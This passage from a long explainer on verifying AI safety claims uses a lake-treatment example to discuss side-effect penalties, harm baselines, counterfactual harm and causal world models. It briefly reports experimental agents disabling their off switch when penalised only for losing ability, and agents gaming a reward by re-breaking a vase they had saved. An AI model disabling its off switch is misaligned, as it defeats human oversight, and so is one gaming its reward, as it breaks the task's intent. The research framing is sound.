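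task reward − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose the auxiliary goals are arranging flowers and mopping the floor, and the AI could earn 10 points on each. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer arrange the flowers, and the shards reduce the value of mopping to 8. The changes add up to 10 + 2 = 12 out of 20, or 0.6. With λ at 0.5, breaking the vase reduces the task reward by 0.3 points.

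The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and tested the method in five small grid worlds, where an agent could do things like bump into a person or push a crate into a corner it couldn't be moved out of. The agent with the full method got the best available outcome in all five, and in some tests as few as five random goals were enough. An agent that can do one thing in a room can usually do many others there, so preserving a few abilities tends to preserve the rest.

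The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an AI that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost every goal. In the experiments, AIs penalised only for losses disabled the switch. However, an AI that avoids all large changes in its abilities may also avoid improvements that people would welcome.

These penalties are hard to turn into a certificate. A penalty discourages damage without limiting it, so a large enough reward can outweigh the death of a lake. Requiring d to stay below some threshold would set a limit, but a lake manager would find a loss of 0.2 in relative reachability much harder to judge than a 1 in 100 chance of a fish kill. The average also gives every state equal weight unless somebody supplies other weights, which involves much of the work of writing a list. And a general penalty covers only states that the model can represent, so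 it protects an unlisted snail only if the model contains snails.

Overman and Bayati (2026) add in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that attainable utility preservation gives no principled way to choose the penalty weight λ and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their replacement adjusts the weight after each failure. This controls the long-run rate of failures but cannot undo an irreversible one, such as the death of a lake's fish.

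An experiment with language models in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) shows the trade-off between avoiding harm and being useful. Agents could grant favours to other teams, and some of these favours could damage the work of an absent team. Penalising harm to the absent team reduced the share of such favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer of them (70.5%, down from 77.5%), and the success rate of the teams asking for help fell by the same 7 percentage points.

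### What other people can still do

Klassen and colleagues count a change as a harmful side effect if it stops somebody else from reaching a goal they could have reached before. In their example, a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or a pile of wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals and scores 3. The truck can also clean up to three squares, and a plan that uses this ability well blocks only one goal and scores 1.

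Under that plan, the raccoon can still reach the fountain but has to take a different route from the one it planned. Klassen and colleagues' stricter score counts the existing plans that no longer work, and the better truck plan scores 2 on it. The stricter score makes sense when changing plans takes a lot of money or effort. A town whose water intake becomes unusable may be able to pipe water from another lake, but having to do so is still a harm.

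Goals can also have weights. If each weight is the probability that the next user of the environment has that goal, the plan with the lowest score gives that user the best chance of achieving their goal.

This approach suits the lake quite well because the people concerned can read and correct statements such as "The town can still draw water that meets the drinking standard" and "anglers can still catch trout". It gives less protection to a mussel bed that nobody uses, unless someone includes the mussels in the model as having their own goals. The definitions also assume that other agents act only after the AI has finished, but people use a lake while the AI is treating it.

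*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar idea to train an agent, which earns extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. On its own, this reward gives the agent a reason to interfere. If a person is eating, any future task that involves the food is about to become impossible, so the agent earns more by taking the food away. To avoid this, the method gives no extra reward for tasks that would have become impossible anyway, and it needs a baseline to identify them.

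### Choosing the baseline

Researchers have mainly considered three baselines. The table shows the bad behaviour that each invites, with an example from the lake.

| Baseline | Point of comparison | Behaviour it invites | At the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the AI began | Preventing changes that nature or other people cause | Fencing in fish that migrate every summer |
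| No action | The world as it would be if the AI had never acted | Undoing the intended effect after earning the reward | Adding phosphorus in October, when the period in the claim is over |
| Stepwise no action | The world as it would be if the AI had skipped only its latest action | Letting a harm that it has set in motion run its course | Opening a sluice to let in a barge, then leaving it open while the lake drains |

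In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues produced the first two behaviours in simple grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal square. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would be irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. The vase breaks in the no-action baseline, so several versions of the agent saved it, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break.

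The stepwise baseline avoids both problems because it compares each action only with skipping that action. Once the agent has saved the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe. But comparing only the immediate results would miss delayed effects. When an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is not yet broken, and by the time it lands, the break is part of the baseline. Researchers therefore use a model to predict what would happen later with and without the action.

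Looking ahead can still leave an agent with no reason to prevent a side effect it has set in motion. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shops, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for this when it opens the door. From then on, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. The baseline of doing nothing can also be dangerous. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so an AI driver that spills the coffee counts as doing no damage compared with this baseline.

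The 2018 paper favoured the stepwise baseline, and the 2020 paper recommended comparing with no action from the beginning. They disagree because undoing one's own effects is right when it reverses a side effect, as closing the door does, but wrong when it reverses the point of the task, as putting the vase back on the belt does. A baseline alone can't distinguish these cases, but a specification can, because it states the intended effect separately. For a certificate, it seems best to compare the whole plan with no action from the start, leave the intended effect out of the comparison, and continue the comparison well past the end of the task. The phosphorus in October would then appear in the plan, where a reviewer could object to it.

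"No action" still needs a definition. It may mean that nobody treats the lake, or that the AI is switched off and the managers carry on as before. The difference can be large. After a dry winter, the risk of a fish kill is 0.01 without treatment and 0.02 with it. Compared with an untreated lake, treatment raises the risk by 0.01. But the managers used to treat after 80% of dry winters. If they would do so again, the risk without the AI is:

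0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.018

Against this baseline, the AI adds only 0.002. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one is relevant to whether the AI should replace the managers, and the larger one to whether to put salts in the water. A certificate for the treatment should use the untreated lake as its baseline. Otherwise almost any harmful practice could pass on the grounds that someone else would have done the same.

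### Harm in the individual case

The lake's specification sets a limit of 0.015 for fish kills. If this is a limit on the rise in risk compared with no treatment, the proposal passes, because 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. In the notation used for the bloom claim, with the clock starting in spring after a dry winter, the limit is:

Δ@0 (I₁, I₀) . P≤0.015 (fish kill)

A limit on the total risk in a treated summer would give the opposite result, since 0.02 is more than 0.015.

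The rise in risk is a net figure, the deaths that treatment causes minus the deaths it prevents. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows why this can matter with a medical example. Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are the same, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. Treatment 2 does so in 10% of cases, since half of the allergic patients would have recovered without it.

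Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing each case with what would have happened in that same case under a default action, such as no treatment. Write Yₐ for the outcome under the action, Y₀ for the outcome under the default, U for how good an outcome is for the person affected, and E for the average over cases. Then:

expected harm = E[ max(0, U(Y₀) − U(Yₐ)) ]

Expected benefit is defined like expected harm, but with the two terms swapped, and benefit minus harm equals the average improvement. For an AI that maximises the average improvement, any amount of harm is therefore offset by an equal amount of benefit. Richens and colleagues give harm more weight by subtracting an extra multiple of it from the quantity the AI maximises. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, based on data from randomised trials, they found a dose with 90% less expected harm than the most effective dose and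 only 2% less effect on symptoms.

They also prove that no ordinary objective can replace this comparison. If an AI's objective depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, then under mild conditions some change in how outcomes arise would lead the AI to choose needlessly harmful actions, even after retraining.

### Why the caused fish kills are uncertain

Now suppose that the limit of 0.015 applies to harm in this sense, meaning summers with a fish kill that would not have happened without the treatment. Take 1,000 summers after dry winters. Let c be the number in which the fish die only if someone treats the lake, p the number in which they die only if nobody does, and b the number in which they die either way. The two known risks give:

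c + b = 20 (kills with treatment)

p + b = 10 (kills without treatment)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives c − p = 10, or c = 10 + p. Since p can be anything from 0 to 10, c can be anything from 10 to 20. The probability that treatment causes a fish kill therefore lies between 0.01 and 0.02, and the limit of 0.015 falls in the middle of that range.

The table shows three possibilities that fit the known risks equally well.

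| Kills per 1,000 summers | Treatment prevents no kills | The two risks are independent | Treatment prevents every untreated kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with treatment (c) | 10 | 19.8 | 20 |
| Only without treatment (p) | 0 | 9.8 | 10 |
| Either way (b) | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Caused harm within 0.015? | Yes | No | No |

The treatment meets the limit only if it prevents at most 5 of the 10 kills that would occur without it. More data of the same kind would not show whether it does, for the same reason that the lake table could not show how often treatment causes blooms.

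Knowing the mechanism could help. If untreated fish die mainly because blooms use up the oxygen, a treatment that prevents blooms probably prevents many of these deaths. Since the totals are fixed, every kill that treatment prevents implies another that it causes, which pushes c towards 20.

A cautious verifier uses the top of the range because, as Richens and colleagues point out, if an upper bound on the harm is within the limit, the harm is too. At the lake, the upper bound is 0.02, so the verifier can't certify a limit of 0.015 on caused harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a similar approach to software that advises human experts, where harm means that an expert who would have been right alone is wrong when using the software. Depending on the assumptions, the data allow either an estimate of the average harm or only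 a bound on it.

Whether this should stop the treatment depends on who is harmed. If the owners care about how many fish kills happen, not which summers they happen in, the rise in risk is the right measure and the proposal passes. If the same numbers applied to people falling ill from their drinking water, sparing one household would not make up for poisoning another. The limit should then apply to caused harm, and the operator would have to find a safer dose or new evidence about the mechanism.

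### When two definitions of harm disagree

Suppose the salts kill the fish in May, and a heatwave in August would have killed them anyway. Under the basic definition in *Counterfactual harm*, the treatment did no harm that year because the fish would have been dead by autumn either way, although most people would say the salts killed them.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm in a way that matches most people's judgment in this case. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse than a default level of wellbeing and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. When testing for causation, we may hold some facts fixed as they actually were. The heatwave did not actually kill the fish, because they were already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the salts, the fish live. So the salts caused the deaths,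 and if the default is a living fish, the salts harmed the fish.

The definition of Beckers and colleagues has its own difficult cases. Richens and colleagues describe one in which a soldier is drowning in a river while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did, so on the basic counterfactual definition the officer did no harm. On the definition of Beckers and colleagues, we can hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot. If we then imagine a rescue, neither sniper shoots and the soldier lives, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier by failing to attempt a rescue that could not have worked.

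The two groups also disagree about defaults. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default action is the standard treatment, a doctor who gives it and sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction would count as having done no harm, because the action is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that anyone asking about the harm done by a drug should compare it with no drug. Both definitions therefore depend on someone choosing a sensible default.

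The definition of Beckers and colleagues also depends on which options the model includes. In one of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob, because it would otherwise hit a stationary car and injure him more severely. This counts as harm but not as "strict harm", since the alternative was worse. Bob argues that the car should have alerted him so that he could have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes alerting Bob, and he would have steered around it safely, the harm becomes strict. Similarly, in the lake example, a fish kill from a full dose looks more excusable if the model leaves out the half dose.

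The choice of definition also affects the fish-kill figures. If treatment prevents no kills, it causes 10 per 1,000 summers under the basic counterfactual definition, and the proposal passes. In another 10 summers, the fish die with or without treatment. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, these kills count as harm whenever the salts actually kill the fish. The total could then be as high as 20, so assuming that treatment prevents no kills is no longer enough to certify it.

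For cases like the heatwave, the specification can avoid the dispute by giving dates. It could, for example, limit fish kills that happen before the end of July. By then, the fish are dead with treatment and alive without it, so both definitions count the treatment as harmful.

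## What the world model must contain

The specification for the lake now mentions chlorophyll, fish kills, a second treatment, several dates and a comparison with an untreated lake. The verifier can check it only if the world model represents all of these and can calculate how treatment affects chlorophyll and fish kills. The model need not be complete, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, so it can leave out anything that makes no difference to the claim, such as the colour of the boat.

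### Working back from the claim

A modeller can find most of what the model must contain by tracing the causal graph from both ends. They work backward from each outcome in the specification to its causes, then to the causes of those causes, and so on. They also work forward from the action to what it changes and what those changes lead to. The model should include every causal path from the action to an outcome, along with the confounders and anything that makes the action more or less effective.

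A theorem described in *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives a reason to include upstream causes in the world model. Under certain assumptions, and for almost all worlds, if an agent would choose perfectly after every change in conditions, anyone who knew those choices could reconstruct the causal graph of everything upstream of the outcome, along with the probabilities. A nearly perfect agent's choices reveal part of the graph. An AI that copes with every change at the lake has therefore in effect learned the upstream causes, and a reviewer whose model lacks some of them knows less about the lake than the AI does.

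The verifier needs some information that the graph doesn't show, such as the timing of effects. If the water turns acid for two days after the treatment, fish could die, but a model with monthly steps would show only a slightly more acid April. The model also has to run past September, when the bloom claim ends, because side effects may continue after that.

The model also needs starting conditions, in this case the state of the lake on the day of treatment. Someone has to sample the water, because even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal that state. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of whether a molecule is toxic to humans, which depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

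Finally, the model must include the range of conditions in which its equations hold. Developers of self-driving cars call this the operational design domain, which covers conditions such as road type and weather. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the idea to general AI systems, which otherwise have too many possible uses for anyone to assess the risks. The lake model applies to lakes like those in the records, treated in spring with doses that past managers used, and the certificate should lapse outside that range.

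### A checklist for the lake

The right-hand column of the table shows what a verifier could wrongly certify if the modeller left out one item and got the rest right.

| Item | Why the model needs it | False certificate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | It affected both past treatment and blooms | Treating every year gives a 0.90 chance of a clear summer (the true figure is 0.825) |
| Phosphorus | More of it arrives from the land and the sediment during the summer | A spring dose that binds the phosphorus in the water keeps the lake clear until September |
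| Acidity | The salts make the water more acid, which can keep more aluminium dissolved | Treatment adds nothing to the risk of a fish kill (after a dry winter it adds 0.01) |
| Buffering | This is the water's capacity to absorb acid, and it differs between lakes | A dose that was safe in one lake is safe in this one |
| Fish | Species and age affect how much aluminium a fish survives | No fish will die, because the concentration is safe for adult trout |
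| Outflow | It carries treated water downstream | The treatment harms nothing, because the model stops at the dam |
| Managers | They may add a second dose in July | The limit on fish kills holds, although the calculation assumed a single dose |

If the model leaves out acidity, the treatment passes any limit on the rise in the risk of a fish kill, even a limit of 0.005 that it would actually exceed. Omissions can also block a good treatment. If the model leaves out the oxygen that blooms use up, we can't use it to show that preventing a bloom may save fish.

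A checklist can't include a variable that nobody has thought of. *The Moonrise Problem* recounts how, on 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, a possibility the system's designers had not foreseen. The officials who met to assess the threat doubted the report because of facts that did not come from the radar: the system was new, tensions were fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

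Omissions can also develop over time. A 2026 technical paper from NASA warns that a system can satisfy its documented requirements while relying on unexamined or outdated premises. The lake records, for instance, come from years when farmers used a certain amount of fertiliser, and may no longer apply if that amount has changed. It would help to note beside each checklist item why someone believes it and when they last checked it.

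### Which actions count as the treatment

The model represents treating the lake as setting A to 1, but the actual treatment involves a boat, a pump and several loads of salts. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that a model makes testable predictions only once someone has specified which real actions correspond to which interventions, and that researchers often skip this step.

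Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined conversation. Sofia believes that a quantity A causes another quantity B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, and A changes too. Sofia replies that he must also have intervened on A, and she is satisfied only when he finds a way to change B without changing A. Her prediction can't fail, because she accepts an action as the right intervention only if its result matches the prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if actions are interpreted this way, no experiment can refute a model that fits the observations.

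The same thing could happen at the lake. Suppose the boat stirs up sediment, the sediment releases phosphorus and the lake blooms. Someone defending the model could say this was not do(A=1) because the crew also disturbed the sediment. To rule out this defense, the certificate should define the treatment in advance as a procedure that specifies the product, dose, equipment and dates. If crews follow the procedure and blooms are clearly more frequent than predicted, the model is wrong.

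### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, as they do specifications, by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Level | Kind of world model | At the lake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the AI's training data and design | The AI proposes doses that resemble past ones |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts sensor readings |
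| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they already have | An AI proposes many causal graphs, and scientists check that it gives enough weight to the published ones |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | Lake scientists check every arrow and equation |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | A proof connects the equations for mixing and chemistry to basic physics |
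| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | The ordering software can never request more than a set tonnage |

A level 1 simulator might predict the lake's behavior very well, but a reviewer could not see whether it includes the causal path from acidity to gills. In a level 3 model, the reviewer can check for an arrow that represents this path.

Level 5 is the safest because it assumes nothing about the world, but for the same reason it can't support a claim about algae. Level 4 could in principle, because current physics is accurate in the conditions that matter here, and the specification would also require the AI to keep the system within those conditions. The main obstacle is the immense computation required. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building such models in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

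One system can use different levels for different parts. An operator might verify the dosing pump to a high level, use audited causal models for the algae and fish, and accept something weaker still for the people around the lake. Level 3 seems the right aim for most of the lake model, if a model at that level can be built.

### When a coarse model keeps the guarantee

All these models are simplified; the lake model, for instance, has only two kinds of winter. A simplification is a sound abstraction if the coarse model allows for everything the detailed system can do. A proof that the coarse model never reaches a bad state then also applies to the detailed system.

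To state this formally, let f be the rule for how the detailed system moves from one state to the next, g the same rule for the coarse model, and r the relation that translates detailed states into coarse ones. The abstraction is sound if:

(f, then r) ≼ (r, then g)

Whenever the detailed system can step from one state to another, the coarse model allows a step between the translations of those two states.

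Suppose a lake's buffering ranges from 0 to 10 units, each load of salts uses up one unit, and the fish are in danger at 0. A coarse model has three states: high (5 to 10), low (1 to 4) and none (0). One load takes a lake at 8 to 7, which is still high, but takes a lake at 5 to 4, which is low. A sound model must therefore allow for a high lake to end up either high or low after one load, and for a low lake to end up either low or none.

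This model correctly proves that one load can't take a high lake to none. It can't prove the same for two loads, because it allows the first to take a lake from high to low and the second to take it from low to none. In fact, every high lake can take four loads, so the model keeps the guarantee but fails to certify three more loads that would have been safe.

Now suppose the modeller writes that a high lake stays high, since this is true for five of the six values in the band. It then follows from the model that a high lake can take any number of loads. In reality, the tenth load uses up the buffering of even the best-protected lake. The guarantee is lost because the modeller described what usually happens instead of everything that can happen.

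For causal models, the test has to cover interventions. One can intervene in the detailed model and then simplify the result, or simplify the model first and then intervene in the coarse version. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) calls the mismatch between the two results the abstraction error.

In a well-known case of this error, described in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), researchers assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered their total cholesterol, and the studies seemed to conflict. LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease, while HDL cholesterol lowers it. In a simple model from *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), a person with high LDL and low HDL has a 0.9 chance of heart disease. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) calculates that the chance is 0.1 when the levels are reversed. Total cholesterol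 is the same in both cases, so setting it to that level has no single effect on the risk. A coarse model that gave a range of 0.1 to 0.9 would be sound but almost useless. Modelling only total aluminium in the lake would be a similar mistake if the dissolved part harms gills much more than the particles do.

A coarse model can also be adequate for some actions but not others. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) describes an object first by its velocity, height and mass and then, more coarsely, by its energy. The coarse description works only if nobody is allowed to change the mass. Similarly, a variable that records only whether a lake was treated may be adequate while everyone uses the usual dose, but not once the AI can choose the dose. The model should therefore list the actions it covers.

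When some error is unavoidable, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) offers two ways to measure it, by the worst case or by the average. The average suits a coarse model meant to ignore rare cases, such as the ideal gas law, which physicists apply only to gases in equilibrium. The worst case suits a limit on fish kills better, because the rare cases may be the ones in which fish die. The average also requires a probability for each case, which sometimes nobody can justify.

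### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In the lake records, 500 of 1,000 winters were dry, which supports a probability of 0.5 that next winter will be dry. No such record exists for whether a new farm will open upstream or how a changing climate will alter the winters, so no particular probability is justified. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both kinds of uncertainty.

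Suppose the old winters are no longer a guide, and let d be the probability that next winter is dry. If the AI treats the lake whatever the winter is like, the chance of a clear summer is:

0.95d + 0.70(1 − d) = 0.70 + 0.25d

If d is 0.5, this gives the familiar 0.825. If experts can say only that d is between 0.4 and 0.6, the chance is between 0.80 and 0.85. If they can't narrow d down, the chance is between 0.70 and 0.95, and a cautious verifier has to use 0.70. The verifier can confirm the required 0.90 only if someone can show that d is at least 0.8.

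Giving d as a range lets a reader of the certificate see whether the result rests on 1,000 recorded summers or on no data. Setting d to 0.5, because there are two kinds of winter and no reason to expect one more than the other, would hide this difference, since the result would again be 0.825.

The modeller can't simply choose one pessimistic value of d in advance, because the least favourable value depends on the claim. The gain over no treatment is:

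0.15d + 0.40(1 − d) = 0.40 − 0.25d

This gain is smallest when dry winters are common, but the chance of a clear summer is smallest when they are rare. With d between 0.4 and 0.6, the gain is between 0.25 and 0.30, so the treatment meets the comparative claim of at least 0.25 but misses the absolute claim of 0.90 over the whole range. The world model should keep the range of d and leave the verifier to find the worst value for each claim.

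### People as sets of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is accurate and easy to understand, since such a model would amount to a human-level AI. They suggest that the world model should instead list things that people might do, and that the verifier should check the specification against every one of them. With this approach, which computer scientists call nondeterminism, the modeller doesn't have to predict which behaviour people will choose, but it can be impossible to draw useful conclusions.

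Under the bloom claim, any summer with a second dose is a failure. If the model lets the managers add a second dose whenever they like, they could add one every July. The verifier then cannot guarantee a probability of success above 0, even after a dry winter.

To get a useful result, the modeller has to justify a smaller set of behaviours. Suppose the managers agree to add a second dose only after chlorophyll has passed the bloom threshold. They then step in only during summers that have already failed, so after a dry winter the guarantee returns to 0.95. The set can also include random behaviours. If, based on their history, the managers add an unnecessary dose in at most 2% of summers, the guarantee is at least 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, which still passes.

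The guarantee now depends on the agreement being kept or on the managers acting as they have in the past, so the certificate has to list that as an assumption. Some of these assumptions are much safer than others. Locking up the spare salts gives more assurance than a promise not to use them, and the size of a farmer's slurry tank is a firmer limit than the farmer's usual habits. Past habits are especially unreliable where people may change their behaviour in response to the model.

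### Putting the parts together

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes a problem with self-driving cars in which the perception software, the test simulator and the written safety argument may each define the car's operating limits differently.

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, University of York, 2026) proposes combining a causal model with explicit rules and probabilities. The resulting model covers the system's surroundings, context and internal condition, and defines the circumstances in which the system can operate safely. The paper applies the model to driving, using it to analyse hazards and derive safety requirements. For example, fog reduces how far a camera can see, and a car that needs more than that distance to stop could collide with something.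 Tracing this causal path would yield a speed limit that depends on visibility.

At the lake, tracing the causal path from the salts through acidity to the gills would give the minimum level of buffering the water needs before anyone may treat it. The model's operating limits would then follow from the causes in the model, and a reviewer could ask which harm each limit prevents. The driving examples show how to write such an analysis. It would take a comparison with ordinary hazard analysis to show whether engineers overlook fewer hazards with this method.

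The parts of a world model also need different branches of mathematics. Phosphorus changes continuously, a pump is either on or off, the weather is random, and the managers are modelled as a set of possible behaviours. The events leading to a harm may involve all of these, as when a pump sticks, the lake gets too much salt and a manager responds by closing the outflow. If each part has its own notation, somebody has to translate by hand wherever two parts meet, and the verifier can't check the translation.

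The British research programme that Ammann directs therefore aims to create a common language for expressing and combining differential equations, random processes, sets of possible behaviours and other kinds of model. It would handle both known probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, on which the SQL database language was later built. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

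For scientific models, including ecological ones, Ammann expects the programme may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. This presumably means checking that the parts of a model agree with each other and with the evidence. Such a check would catch a lake model that used two different figures for buffering. But a model with no link between acidity and gills can be consistent, and a proof based on it would still certify the treatment as harmless to fish.

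## Building the causal model

An arrow from acidity to gills goes into the lake model only if someone has a reason to draw it. The reason can come from an expert, old records, an experiment, or an AI that writes and compares candidate models, but none of these is enough alone.

### Drawing the graph by hand

Engineers write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists do the same for epidemics and particle collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues think writing a model by hand gives the clearest view of its assumptions and the conditions in which it holds, but they warn that hand-built models may not be accurate enough for sensitive ecosystems.

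An expert can draw an arrow for a mechanism that doesn't appear in the records, such as the effect of a dose nobody has tried. But experts overlook some mechanisms, and they disagree with one another.

### Two graphs that fit the same records

Suppose the lake records listed whether phosphorus in the water was low or high each spring, instead of whether the winter was dry. The counts are the same as before, with low phosphorus replacing dry winters. One expert thinks the managers tested the water and mostly treated when phosphorus was already low. Another thinks the treatment lowered the phosphorus.

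| | Phosphorus affects treatment | Treatment affects phosphorus |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows | phosphorus → treatment, phosphorus → blooms, treatment → blooms | treatment → phosphorus, phosphorus → blooms, treatment → blooms |
| Share of springs with low phosphorus if the AI always treats | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a clear summer if the AI always treats | 0.825 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a clear summer if it never treats | 0.55 | 0.40 |

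In the first graph, phosphorus is a confounder, so the calculation is the same as for the winter. In the second, the treatment works partly by lowering phosphorus, so the 0.90 in the records is also the right figure for the AI. Both graphs reproduce the counts for all 1,000 summers, but the proposal passes with one and fails with the other.

Causal discovery is the attempt to infer a causal graph from data. Many of its algorithms check whether two variables become unrelated once the values of certain others are known, which would rule out a direct arrow between them. In these records, each pair of the three variables stays related even when the value of the third is known. There are six ways to draw arrows between all three pairs without making a loop, and all six fit the records.

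Observational data can show the direction of some causal links. Suppose rainfall and fertiliser use are unrelated across all years, but among years with high phosphorus, the dry ones tend to have heavy fertiliser use. Barring coincidence, phosphorus can't be a cause of either. But with only two variables, even unlimited data generally can't show which one causes the other, as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

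At the lake, the cheapest remedy is a date. If the managers took their phosphorus samples before they treated, the second graph is impossible.

### Changing things on purpose

An experiment could also settle the matter. If somebody treats randomly chosen lakes and phosphorus falls in those lakes but not in the others, treatment affects phosphorus.

Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, study agents built on language models that run several connected services, such as payment and shipping. They prove that if a hidden factor influences both the agent's actions and the outcomes, even the best predictor trained on records makes an error under intervention that more records can't remove. At the lake with unrecorded winters, that predictor gives 0.90 when the true figure is 0.825, which adds 0.075², or about 0.0056, to its average squared error. In a simulated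 system, they raised the strength of the hidden factor from 0 to 1, and the squared error of a predictor trained on records rose from 0.043 to 16.3. The error of a model that used the true causal graph stayed near 0.040.

They also work out how many trials it takes to find the links. Let q be the chance that a trial really includes the intervention, and r the chance that it then detects the response to a real link. Their method keeps a link after a single detection. With L real links and N independent trials of each:

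P(at least one real link is missed) ≤ L × e^(−Nqr)

To keep this probability at or below δ, it is enough that:

N ≥ ln(L/δ) / (qr)

For 20 links, 95% confidence, and q and r both one half, this is ln(400) / 0.25 = 23.97, or 24 trials per link. An experimenter can treat a lake about once a year, so testing the links that start from the treatment would take 24 years on one lake or one season on 24 similar lakes.

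This result limits missed links but not false ones. Suppose a trial of a nonexistent link produces an apparent response 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in 24 trials is then 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 0.71. If 20 of the 90 possible links between ten variables are real, testing the other 70 this way would add about 50 false links. More trials per link would add even more. Song and Cai check whether responses recur with a consistent direction and delay, but the theorem doesn't cover that check. A stricter rule, such as requiring several detections, would admit fewer false links but require more trials. False links matter because one reversed arrow can change 0.825 to 0.90, as with phosphorus.

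An AI given the correct causal graph may not use it well. On 134 simulated household tasks, agents given the true graph completed 42.5%, compared with 41.8% for agents with no world model and 49.6% for agents using Song and Cai's full method. In another test, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of agents with the true graph from 45% to 75%. These results are a reason to give the graph to a verifier that calculates with it, and not only to a language model that reads it.

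### How well an AI can learn a graph

Madapathi's simulations show what is possible in good conditions. They used five random systems with ten variables and two with 20. The training data covered 10,000 steps, with random actions setting one variable at a time. The causal model started with every possible arrow, and training applied a small penalty for each one that remained. A planner then used the model to simulate six candidate actions three steps ahead. It discarded any that would push a safety variable over a threshold, and took no action if no candidates were left.

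With 10 variables, the model recovered the graph exactly in all 15 runs. With 20 variables, it missed 2 to 4 of the 56 to 66 links and added no false ones. The table gives the safety violations on the scale used earlier, where 0 is the score with a perfect model and 1 is the score without a model.

| System | Causal model, learned graph | Causal model, true graph | Best unstructured model |
|---|---|---|---|
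| 10 variables | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 20 variables | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

With 10 variables, the advantage over unstructured models is within the noise, and with 20 it rests on only two systems. The column for the true graph is more informative, because a quarter to a third of the avoidable violations remained even with every arrow right. Madapathi attributes these to noisy measurements and imperfectly fitted equations. A lake model with a perfect graph could likewise have the wrong numbers in its equations.

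The version that learned its own variables scored 0.68 and 0.90. For example, an action on the third measured variable was applied to the model's third internal variable, but nothing in training made the two correspond. People should therefore choose at least the variables that the action sets and those that appear in the specification.

Madapathi also withdraws an earlier claim that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In every run, the earlier model had learned a graph with no arrows. On the ten-variable system, its graph differed from the true one by 8 arrows, which Madapathi had taken as a sign of precision, but the true graph had only 8 arrows, so the model had missed all of them. The safety test didn't reveal the problem because each action set the safety variable or the goal variable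 directly, so the arrows made no difference. The unsafe values also lay outside the range used in training. Once Madapathi moved them into that range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

A good safety score is weak evidence that a causal graph is correct unless the test includes indirect harms, such as when acidity causes aluminium to reach the gills.

### Models that an AI writes or weighs

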